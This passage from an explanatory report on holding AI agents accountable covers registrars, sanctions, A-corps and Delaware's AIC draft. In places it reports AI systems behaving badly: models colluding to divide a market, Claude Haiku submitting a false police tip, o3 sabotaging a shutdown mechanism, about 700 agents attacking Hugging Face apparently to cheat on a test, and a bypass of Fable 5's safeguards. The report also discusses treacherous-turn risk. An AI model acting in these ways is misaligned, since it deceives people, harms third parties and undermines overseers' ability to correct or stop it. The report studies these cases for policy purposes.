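Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against computer intrusion. California's suit supports this view. Bonta filed it under general laws on business practices and public nuisance, less than four months after OpenAI admitted its role. The European Commission and the ICO also had enough power to ask questions, and the Commission may soon go further.

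The argument for new institutions is that existing ones relied on OpenAI for most of what they knew. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, decided when to report it, set the limits of the outside investigation and told California how often it had lost control. Without its review, Services Australia might never have learned of the intrusion. NPR notes that the AI companies' agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly is not binding. According to LBC, members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits and letting federal authorities halt AI models. Some would also change who is liable.

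Enforcement can make this dependence worse. OpenAI's report of more than 80 losses of control is now evidence against the company, so another developer might search its records less thoroughly. A legislature could counter this by reducing penalties for incidents that a developer reports promptly and raising them for incidents it conceals. Regulators would also need their own access to test records, or they would rarely detect concealment.

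The cases so far suggest that existing law is enough to start a lawsuit, but nobody yet knows whether it is enough to win one. The evidence for new rules is stronger on disclosure. If OpenAI had been required to tell the victim within 72 hours, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before the email arrived. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency could have shortened the eight weeks before that.

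## Who decides that a rule was broken, and who carries out the sanction?

Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach within 72 hours, somebody would still have had to decide whether the company had broken a rule, and somebody would have had to carry out any penalty. One organisation can do both, as when a marketplace judges a complaint and then closes the seller's account. Courts usually leave carrying out the penalty to others. For example, a judge orders the joinery to pay, and its bank transfers the money.

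### One ruling, many enforcers

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) presents a mathematical model of a legal order without police. One recognised body rules on what counts as wrong, and private parties carry out all the punishment. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers who pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save the cost of supply by delivering something worthless, and the buyers can respond only by refusing to buy in the next period.

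Suppose two buyers each pay a seller $100 a month for timber that costs the seller $55 to supply, and the seller values next month's money at 90% of today's. Cheating one buyer by not delivering the timber saves the seller $55. If only the cheated buyer stays away next month, the seller loses $45 in profit, worth $40.50 today, so it still gains by cheating. If both buyers stay away, the lost profit is worth $81 today, which is more than the seller saved.

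The buyers therefore have to act together, but they may disagree about what counts as cheating. A workshop with no stock might treat a late delivery as a serious breach, while one with a full yard might not care. The recognised body gives them all the same answer about whether someone cheated. It can be a court, a guild or a group of village elders. It doesn't need the power to punish anyone.

Each buyer also needs a reason to join a boycott, since staying away means giving up a worthwhile purchase. In the model, a buyer that wasn't cheated joins to show that it still supports the system. If it kept buying, the others would conclude that joint boycotts had ended, and the seller would be free to cheat either buyer. Buyers support the system only while they expect the rulings to protect them too. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the body making the rulings needs general and stable rules,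 impersonal reasoning and an open process. They cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places where law apparently worked without a central enforcer.

Applied to the timber case, a court or registrar would decide whether the joinery's agent had sent the forged bank confirmation. Firms that had never dealt with the supplier could then act on the ruling:

| Who carries out the sanction | What it can stop | Who else may suffer |
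|---|---|---|
| Timber merchants | New orders from the agent | The joinery's customers |
| A marketplace | The joinery's account | The joinery's other agents |
| A bank or payment firm | The agent's payments | Staff who share the account |
| A hosting company | The agent's software | Anyone whose software runs under the same account |
| The developer | The agent's access to the model | Every other customer, if the developer can't single out the joinery |

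They would all need the same ruling in a form their software could check, such as a signed notice with the agent's identifier, the restricted activity, an end date and a place to appeal. If the notice had no end date, some merchants might keep refusing the joinery after the registrar had cleared it.

Cooperation is easier in the model than it would be among thousands of firms, because both buyers can see every delivery and a boycott fails unless both take part. With thousands of firms, a single timber merchant could keep selling to the joinery without ruining the boycott, which is one reason to add a legal duty to check the register. The recognised body in the model also has no reason to protect people whose help it doesn't need. If small workshops buy too little for their boycott to hurt a large timber company, the body might ignore their complaints.

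### An experiment with public penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a published set of penalties would stop language models from colluding. In each run, two models managed competing firms that made the same two products. Every round, each model chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as output rose. The models couldn't talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes on their plans.

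Such firms can profit by dividing the market between them. The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price was 100 minus half the number of units sold. One firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, while the other firm had the opposite costs. If they compete on both products, each price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less, it can charge 70 and earn 1,800. Buyers then get fewer units at a higher price, although nobody has discussed a deal.

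The researchers compared three regimes. Under the first, the firms simply pursued profit. Under the second, their prompts also contained a ban on collusion, with no penalty for breaking it. The third used a "governance graph", a public file listing every status a firm could have, what would move it from one status to another, and the consequences. A monitoring program looked for suspicious patterns in the public market data, such as one firm dominating a product. Another applied the penalties and could make only the moves listed in the graph. Every round, both firms received a notice with their current status, the penalties they risked and how to recover.

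A firm began as "active". After suspicious conduct it could receive a warning, which cost nothing, and then a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round. As a last resort, the program could suspend the firm and force its production to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired on their own. A fined firm could return to active status through clean conduct. It could also earn a credit to lower its fine by one level after two consecutive rounds in which the market had recovered. Without a way back, a firm would have more reason to hide its collusion than to stop.

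Higher fines make up for a low chance of being caught. With Lin's figures, each firm gains about 356 per round by dividing the market. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters a firm only if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. If the fine is 100% of profit, a 20% chance of a fine is enough to deter it.

Each regime had 90 runs, split equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers graded collusion from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised in one product and dominated its market.

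| Regime | Average tier | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced the average tier in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. The average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

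At least one firm faced enforcement in 81 of the 90 runs, even though the firms could read the penalties. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also rejected 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

This is good evidence that enforcement can work where an instruction alone fails. But unlike the written ban, the graph also gave the firms new feedback every round, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback. Total profits were 16% lower than in the regime without rules, but the fines account for some of that, so the drop doesn't measure how much buyers gained.

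The simulation also left out most of what makes the timber case difficult. The firms couldn't hide their output, leave the market or return under another name, and the program took fines straight from their earnings. One system both judged the firms and punished them, so the experiment didn't test whether independent merchants would carry out someone else's ruling. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and want to test markets with more firms and open communication.

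Under the graph, a fined firm could regain good standing, but it couldn't appeal on the grounds that it had done nothing wrong. Specialisation can be innocent, since a firm has good reason to make more of whatever it produces cheaply. The researchers set the monitor to avoid false accusations, even though this meant missing some collusion in the early rounds.

### When most of the accused are innocent

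False accusations become a much bigger problem when a registrar has to monitor a million agents instead of two firms. Suppose 0.1% of the agents, or 1,000, are breaking a rule, and a detector flags 99% of them, or 990. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 agents that follow the rule, or 9,990, then only about 9% of the flagged agents have broken it.

Automatic revocation would be indefensible at these rates. If each entry is worth $40,000 in future business, as in the earlier example, the registrar would take about $400 million from honest operators to punish 990 violators.

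A short hold is easier to justify. Suppose it costs an honest operator $100 a day, and each violator would otherwise commit one $5,000 fraud in the next few days. Holding every flagged agent costs honest operators $999,000 a day and prevents $4.95 million of fraud. After five days, the hold has cost honest operators more than the fraud would have cost its victims. The registrar can therefore act before hearing from the operators, but it has to hear from them within days. Even a one-day hold would not be justified if each fraud were worth only $500, because a hold prevents more harm than it causes only if a violator would do at least about ten times as much harm as the hold does to an honest operator.

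At one hour per case, hearing all 10,980 cases in five days would take about 275 people. A second automated check could remove most of the false accusations before the hearings. The table assumes that this check and the hearing are each as accurate as the original detector and make mistakes independently.

| Stage | Violators still accused | Honest agents still accused | Sanction the evidence supports |
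|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 990 | 9,990 | A hold of a few days on the risky activity |
| Second check | 980 | 100 | Suspension until a hearing |
| Hearing | 970 | 1 | A fine or revocation |

It is hard to ensure that the two programs make their errors independently. If both read the same falsified log, the second will repeat the first's mistakes. An appeal should likewise go to a different judge, who can consider new evidence. The extra stages let 20 more violators escape, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of clearing nearly 10,000 honest agents.

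Repeated screening makes the problem worse. If the detector checks every agent daily and its errors are independent from day to day, an honest agent has a 97% chance of at least one false flag in a year. If a registrar counted every past flag as a proven violation, almost every honest agent would eventually have a violation on its record.

Checking only the agents that counterparties complain about can make a larger share of the flags correct. Suppose there are 1,000 such agents and 200 of them are violators. The same detector then flags 198 violators and eight honest agents, so 96% of its flags are correct. Complaints are a useful filter only if most of them are honest.

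### A false tip to the police

Agents can make false reports even when nobody wants them to. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

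The tip went to a spam folder and never reached investigators. Police first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to discover the submission and another nine to report it. Officials haven't explained why the tip went to spam, so it's unclear whether another tip like it would reach investigators.

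In PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026), police spokesperson Eric Gripp described another safeguard. Staff must vet every tip before investigators follow it up, because a tip is "a lead to assess — not an established fact". Even if the message had not gone to spam, it alone should not have made anyone a suspect.

A registrar should treat complaints about agents in the same way. If one complaint were enough to suspend an agent, a rival could stop the joinery's purchases by filing one. An agent could also send thousands of differently worded complaints, so a registrar should count the people behind the complaints rather than the messages. Anonymous reports could still start an investigation, which would protect employees who are afraid to give their names, but a suspension could require an identified complainant and evidence that someone else can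 check. The timber supplier meets both requirements, since it holds the signed confirmation and a bank statement showing no payment.

### Eighteen days without two models

A restriction aimed at particular people can end up affecting everyone if whoever carries it out can't identify those people. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every user. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

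Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was a precaution rather than a sanction, because nobody had found that Anthropic had broken a rule. But a sanction on the joinery's agent could affect the developer's other customers in the same way.

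The evidence behind the order is also in doubt. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write equivalent code. If so, the order removed very little danger. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that finding, but outsiders have little evidence to weigh against it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

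Without published reasons, it is also hard to rule out abuse of power. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down earlier in the year after it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That doesn't prove retaliation, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An independent reviewer with access to the confidential evidence could have checked whether the concern was real.

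The government had a reasonable argument for acting first. If the bypass had given attackers abilities that no other model offered, waiting two weeks for a hearing could have been dangerous. But officials could have written the order to expire after a few days unless they renewed it and gave reasons, and to exempt verified users from the start. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

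Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it stops more harmless coding requests than before. The company points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a bypass. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would rate a bypass by how much it lets an attacker do, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. This would make orders more predictable, although a government might hesitate to adopt a scale written by the companies being restrained.

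### Public, private and licensed enforcers

Governments can act quickly when an official gives the order, as happened to Anthropic, but court cases take much longer. *Law at the Speed of AI* criticises courts for answering questions about agents slowly and after the event. However, courts give the accused a hearing and a right of appeal, which an emergency order may not. A public authority's ruling can also bind every firm in the country, so an operator sanctioned by mistake or out of malice can't turn to another firm there.

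A marketplace or payment company can freeze an agent within seconds, and it already has the transaction records. But it may act in its own interest, by tolerating a profitable agent or suspending one that competes with its own. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that companies controlling access to powerful models each set their own criteria for trusting and suspending users. An operator suspended by one marketplace can try another, whether it was treated unfairly or committed fraud. If a few payment companies handled nearly all purchases by agents and copied one another's blacklists, a private ban could be as severe as a government ban, but without a right to a hearing.

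Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a mixed system called a regulatory market. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which work out the technical rules and check that companies follow them. Every company covered must choose a licensed regulator and stay in good standing with it, or face penalties. A regulator that fails to deliver the required results can lose its licence.

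Hadfield designed this for companies that build or use AI, but it could also cover decisions about individual agents. For example, the government might limit both the share of sales that involve forged documents and the share of honest agents that a regulator suspends. If only the first limit existed, regulators could meet it by suspending any agent that looked suspicious. Each regulator would choose its own detectors and hearing procedures.

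The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private membership organisation, already plays a similar role for American stockbrokers. It writes rules for brokers and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve those rules and oversees how FINRA enforces them. But FINRA has no competitors, and Hadfield notes that some critics think it has become too much like a government agency to offer the benefits of a private regulator.

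Hadfield accepts that private regulators competing for customers will want to attract companies with lighter rules. But a regulator loses all its customers if the government withdraws its licence, and the government can credibly threaten this because the customers can move to another regulator. Rivals also have a reason to report a regulator that misrepresents its results. Hadfield still sees a risk that companies will capture their regulators, but thinks it is probably no higher than with public regulators and may well be lower.

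The argument depends on the government being able to measure results, which is hard when violations are rare or hidden. If a regulator oversees 10,000 agents and 0.1% of them break a rule each year, it would have ten violators in an average year. Chance alone would give it 14 or more in about one year out of seven, so a bad year wouldn't prove that it was careless. A regulator that never looked for forged documents might report no violators. The government would need to run its own random checks instead of relying on the regulators' figures.

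In the timber case, the marketplace could stop the joinery's agent from submitting payment documents as soon as the supplier complained. A licensed regulator would hear both sides within five days and decide whether to suspend the agent, and the joinery could appeal to a court. If the regulator also had to compensate honest operators for mistaken holds, the 9,990 false flags in the example above would cost it $999,000 a day, so it would have a strong reason to buy a better detector. It would also need to pay part of the losses caused by violators it had cleared, because otherwise it could save money by never holding anyone.

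## Can the agent itself be punished?

A fine or suspension costs a joinery money, but it may not change how the joinery's AI agent behaves. Some legal scholars want courts to be able to penalise agents too, because the people who run an agent often can't foresee or prevent what it does.

### Fines for something that doesn't want money

Kolt objects in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so fines and confinement may not deter them. The threat of a bad reputation may not deter them either.

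Training agents to value money or freedom could backfire. Suppose the joinery's purchasing agent valued its own savings. It would have a reason to avoid a fine for forgery, but also a reason to take a secret payment from a merchant who overcharges the joinery. Matthew Oliver, a philosopher whom Kolt quotes, says that such programming would create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve". An agent that valued its freedom might also resist shutdown.

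The objection applies to deterrence but not to incapacitation, which works whatever the agent values. Incapacitation also works on an incompetent agent. Threatening a customer service agent would not teach it the right answer to an unfamiliar question, but the company can take it offline.

Incapacitation is limited because it usually comes after the first offence and affects only the agent that committed it. If an operator creates a thousand sub-agents a day, blocking one that offended yesterday does little to stop those created today from offending.

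Some evidence suggests that agents can respond to penalties without valuing money for its own sake. In the collusion experiment with the governance graph, models managing firms for profit colluded less when they faced fines, although the regular notices they received may explain part of the effect. Money mattered to these models because their task was to make a profit. Kolt acknowledges a similar problem with companies, which have no feelings about money either. Fines still influence companies because the people running them have other uses for the money.

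### Why punish the agent as well as its owner?

Arbel and colleagues accept that courts should often hold people liable for what their agents do, but think this leaves a gap. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee going on a murderous rampage in a legal system where only Wal-Mart can be held liable. Wal-Mart can't read every employee's mind or watch everyone all day. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the crime simply by not committing it, so the law needs a way to influence the employee directly.

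They see AI agents in the same position. What an agent pursues depends on its training data, the rewards it received in training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the situation it is in. Nobody knows exactly what goals will result. The joinery's owner could choose a reputable model, write sensible instructions and still not foresee a forgery. Checking every message would cost more than the agent saves.

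The comparison understates what human liability can do, because a developer can retrain a model but Wal-Mart can't rewrite an employee's character. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to retrain even if nobody could have foreseen a particular forgery, and it would discourage operators from using agents for work that often goes wrong. Human liability still leaves a gap, which is widest where victims can't reach a solvent developer or operator, for example when someone has downloaded a model, set an agent running and disappeared.

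### Anna and Betty

To punish an agent, a court has to know where one agent ends and another begins. Thin identity, which links an agent to a responsible person, doesn't establish those boundaries. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thick identity" for dividing models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units, each with its own stable and coherent goals.

They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the goals matter. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law then has to punish both, because they act as one.

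Copies of an AI agent could share a goal or have conflicting ones. If a joinery's purchasing agent and its sub-agent both work only to get cheap oak, deleting the sub-agent does not set back that goal as long as the purchasing agent carries on. If their goals conflict, penalising the purchasing agent may punish the wrong one. A court can't determine which case it is dealing with by inspecting the software.

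### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the problem with a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans own it and AI agents run it. If the joinery set one up to buy timber, it would work like this:

1. A public record names the joinery's owner as the person behind the A-corp. A change of ownership takes effect only once someone records it.
2. The A-corp gets a unique number and a secure digital certificate, which depends on a private key. The owner gives the key to an AI manager, in this case the purchasing agent.
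3. The A-corp holds property in its own name, including its bank balance and the computing time its agents run on. It can make contracts, sue and be sued.
4. The manager gives the sub-agent a token, a limited permission much like the delegation credentials that South and colleagues proposed.
5. The supplier checks the token against a national registry, which should take a fraction of a second.

The law would treat anything an agent does with a valid token as the A-corp's own act. An A-corp couldn't argue, as employers sometimes can, that a sub-agent had gone far outside its job, because the law wouldn't recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor. If the sub-agent were deleted, the A-corp would still exist and still owe the money.

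But if an agent acts without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. This rule makes sense for contracts but works poorly for break-ins. If the sub-agent had hacked into the supplier's accounts instead of sending a forged document, it would have had no reason to show its token, and the supplier would have had to trace the sub-agent by other means.

### Why scarce money might make agents obey the law

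The A-corp is also a reply to Kolt. Arbel and colleagues think a penalty can deter an agent if it interferes with the agent's task, and an A-corp is meant to ensure that penalties do. Every task takes resources, and an agent can't run without computing power. If a court orders the joinery's A-corp to pay $40,000 in damages, the purchasing agent has $40,000 less to spend on oak. On this account, the agent would avoid forgery for the same reason it avoids overpaying. Arbel and colleagues stress that they are describing behaviour, which doesn't require the agent to feel fear or desire.

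Scarcity is also supposed to create thick identity. Because any agent with broad permissions could waste the A-corp's money or get it sued, the manager has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other copy research taxis to the airport but not buy plane tickets. It can grant more permissions as it learns how the other copy uses them. An A-corp run this way would behave like a single agent, so a court could penalise it without knowing how many agents were inside.

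A manager that trusts the wrong agent will lose the A-corp's money. Arbel and colleagues expect such A-corps to go bankrupt, so that over time most remaining A-corps would have coherent goals and careful managers.

### Do agents have lasting goals?

The argument works only if the agent's goal lasts at least until the penalty arrives. A purchasing agent with a standing order to keep the workshop stocked loses something when its budget shrinks next month, but a sub-agent sent to buy one load of oak has nothing to lose after the sale. Arbel and colleagues rely on the manager to supervise such short-lived helpers, though the manager may not last either. If the joinery switches to a new model every few months, the agent that risked the fraud may be gone before the court orders the A-corp to pay.

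Evidence that agents have goals beyond their current task is mixed. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Behaviour that changes with a word or two is weak evidence of a stable goal, and o3 dates from 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence that separate agents can pursue a common aim. About 700 agents joined the attack, apparently expecting it to help the group cheat on a test, but nobody knows whether that aim would have outlasted the test.

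The A-corp's money also has to be scarce, because judgments won't disrupt the agent's plans if the owner refills the account after each one. The amount at stake has to be large too, since a small loss may be too light a penalty, just as losing a register entry may be for a $40,000 forgery.

Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, and they invite sceptics to watch the models adapt. The simulation can show that a model responds to a penalty. It is harder to show that dozens of agents sharing an A-corp would organise themselves around a common goal, and Arbel and colleagues support that claim with an analogy to ordinary companies rather than an experiment.

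### Would bad A-corps disappear quickly enough?

Bankruptcy removes badly organised A-corps slowly, and new ones keep appearing. Suppose half of 1,000 A-corps are badly organised. Each year, 30% of those fail, along with 5% of the rest, and half of the A-corps that replace them are also badly organised. After five years, about 280 would be badly organised, and the number would never fall below about 140.

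Agents work quickly, so A-corps might fail within weeks instead of years. Even with faster turnover, there would always be some badly run A-corps unless new ones learned from the old ones' mistakes. Arbel and colleagues expect this learning to happen, because developers will build better models and users will discover which models manage A-corps well. But new models can also have new faults.

Each bankruptcy also leaves creditors unpaid. If 150 A-corps fail in the first year, each owing $40,000 it can't pay, creditors lose $6 million. Bankruptcy also doesn't reliably select for honesty. An A-corp that forges documents and rarely gets caught will have lower costs than its honest competitors, so it may survive. Market pressure can therefore supplement courts and investigators but not replace them.

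### Agents with money and power

Giving agents property might make a dangerous agent more dangerous. One worry in AI safety is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp could give such a system the money it needs.

Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned agent would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would lead it to do so where authorities can see and confiscate its assets. An agent that can earn money legally also has less to gain by going rogue. If one A-corp went rogue, others that profit from trade and order would have a reason to help stop it. The methods A-corps develop for checking their own sub-agents could also help humans check A-corps.

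These replies work best against an agent that is still weaker than the courts, and a patient agent would wait until it was no longer weaker. It also looks doubtful that agents will restrain one another, since hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. However, those agents had no businesses to lose, and Arbel and colleagues could say that an A-corp would change that.

Hadfield and colleagues consider almost the opposite policy, limiting agents' access to payment systems so that rogue agents can't build up wealth. Governments could restrict the kinds of transactions agents make and set procedures for freezing their accounts. Rules that are too strict might drive agents towards less regulated systems. The two approaches are in tension because an A-corp must have enough money for a fine to matter, and an agent with that much money can do more harm.

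A related fear is that successful A-corps will own much of the economy and leave most people with little wealth or influence. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors, limit their size until they have a good record, or require developers to train models in different ways so that agents don't all share the same goals.

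All of this assumes that voters keep control of the government while A-corps grow rich. Human owners would also have a claim on the profits. The design does not stop one company from owning thousands of A-corps, so a size limit would have to count everything an owner controls.

### Could owners hide behind an A-corp?

Arbel and colleagues would normally give A-corp owners limited liability. Like Werbach, they expect this to encourage people to register. They also think there is no deterrent value in making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented.

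The second reason is weaker than it looks, because an owner who couldn't foresee a particular forgery still decides what the agent may do, which model it runs on and how much money to set aside for accidents. An owner could also withdraw the profits every month and leave almost nothing to compensate victims.

Courts could still pierce the veil if there was fraud, if an A-corp had too little capital, or if its owner mixed its money with their own. Someone who negligently built a harmful agent would also stay liable. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. But they don't say how much capital an A-corp should have, which is often the most important number for a victim.

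### Companies without people in Argentina

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to go further. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he used an article in the Financial Times on 4 June 2026 to propose a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, which could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any. The bill would replace company legislation from 1972. El Cronista explains that current law requires a company to have people behind it, either directly or through other companies that humans represent. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in late August that Argentina's Congress was considering the bill.

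A company with no shareholders would lack the A-corp's main safeguard, an identified human owner. If it ran out of money, a victim would have no owner to pursue, not even for deliberately emptying its accounts. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. Supporters of an ownerless company can't give the answer available to Arbel and colleagues, that an A-corp can always be traced to a known person.

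### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, is planning a more cautious trial. A 2025 resolution asked the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026 (Delaware News, 2025). The resulting draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) with one owner and an AI agent as its manager. During the trial, each owner would have to be a Delaware organisation, each test could last up to two years, and AICs could deal only with other organisations, not individual consumers.

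To address the problem of proving intent, the draft would have courts presume that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. Courts would also presume that the agent and the AIC knew whatever facts the agent held. In the timber case, the supplier could use these presumptions to accuse an AIC of fraud even though no human knew about the forgery.

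The owner would normally not be liable for the AIC's conduct as long as the AIC had adequate capital. The AIC would need to hold at least the minimum cash set by the Secretary of State, and its total assets would have to exceed that minimum plus all its debts. The owner would lose this protection by using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or by letting it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

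The owner must also add money whenever the AIC's capital falls short, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this duty could make the owner cover most of the AIC's debts, although another clause says that the owner is not liable for them, even indirectly. A court would have to reconcile the two. The duty helps victims, but it undermines the theory behind the A-corp, because an agent has less reason to fear losing money that its owner must replace.

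Incapacitation would be simple. The Secretary of State, or an official the Secretary appoints, could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or harming the state's residents. Every applicant would have to swear that it could shut down its agent. The right to challenge a suspension would be weak, because a participant could appeal only to a committee that the Secretary chairs, and the draft rules out any further appeal. The Secretary also appoints two of the committee's ten voting members.

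Critics also have doubts about the people behind the plan. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez promoted it with John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and Nay founded the firm building it. Delaware also has a financial interest, because company taxes and fees already supply about a third of its revenue (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). A corporate-law blog post, *Alternative Entities* (2026), suggests that people may remember the proposal as the moment the AI craze "jumped the shark".

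Supporters answer that companies are already letting agents trade, and that nobody is clearly accountable when something goes wrong. Some states' existing laws may already allow an AI agent to run a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that an essay Nay co-wrote in 2023 found nothing in several states' laws that clearly prevents this. If so, a supervised trial with capital requirements could be safer than leaving people to use ordinary companies for the same purpose. A Delaware legislator told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027.

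### Is legal personhood necessary?

Hadfield and colleagues are undecided about giving agents legal personhood, which would let them sue and be sued. They see some advantages, since an agent with legal duties could owe taxes on its earnings, and businesses might be more willing to deal with an agent they could sue for breaking a contract. But they point out that liability law, property law and ordinary companies already provide ways to hold someone responsible for what agents do, without giving rights to AI systems. Owners might also use personhood to shift their own liability onto an agent.

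Existing law gives the timber supplier most of what an A-corp would. The supplier can sue the joinery for the price of the oak, but the joinery does not have the $40,000. Compulsory insurance could provide the money without creating a new kind of legal person. An A-corp would be more useful where no human was at fault and the agent will keep working, because the sanction could then change what the agent does next. That benefit depends on the claims about lasting goals and scarce money, which remain largely untested.

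### Who would pay for the oak?

Suppose the joinery had put $15,000 into an A-corp before the fraud and still had $6,000 of its own. The A-corp ordered the oak, so the supplier would sue the A-corp. The last row of the table assumes a Delaware-style rule with a minimum of $50,000 in cash.

| Arrangement | Paid by the A-corp | Paid by the joinery | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No A-corp | – | $6,000 | $34,000 |
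| A-corp with $15,000 | $15,000 | Nothing | $25,000 |
| The same, but a court makes the owner pay too | $15,000 | $6,000 | $19,000 |
| A-corp with at least $50,000 in cash | $40,000 | Nothing at first | Nothing |

A court might well make the joinery pay in the third case, since $15,000 is very little for a company that places $40,000 orders. The joinery also received the oak. Under Delaware's draft, an AIC can't transfer property to its owner if that would leave it short of capital, and an owner who knowingly accepts such property must repay the excess.

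The joinery funded the A-corp, so it bears the loss up to the amount it set aside, and the supplier bears whatever neither company can pay. The developer pays nothing unless the supplier can prove a separate claim against it. With a $50,000 minimum, the supplier is safe, but a workshop with nine employees may not be able to afford an A-corp.

The judgment would affect the purchasing agent only by leaving it less to spend. If the joinery closed the A-corp and bought its oak by telephone, the judgment would have incapacitated the agent. If the joinery put in another $40,000 and gave the same agent the key, the agent could go back to buying oak as before.

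## What happens to agents that no one registers?

The joinery would probably register its purchasing agent if the law required it, because it has a workshop, customers and a reputation to protect. But a gang that forges bank confirmations would not register its agents. Critics can therefore argue that a register would burden honest firms while the most dangerous agents stayed unregistered.

Some criminals also drive without valid number plates, but the police can stop a car for that alone. Hadfield proposes requiring businesses to check the registration of agents that approach them, so that an unregistered agent would stand out in the same way. How serious the objection is depends on who runs the agent and how much it needs from businesses that check.

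### Who would stay off the register?

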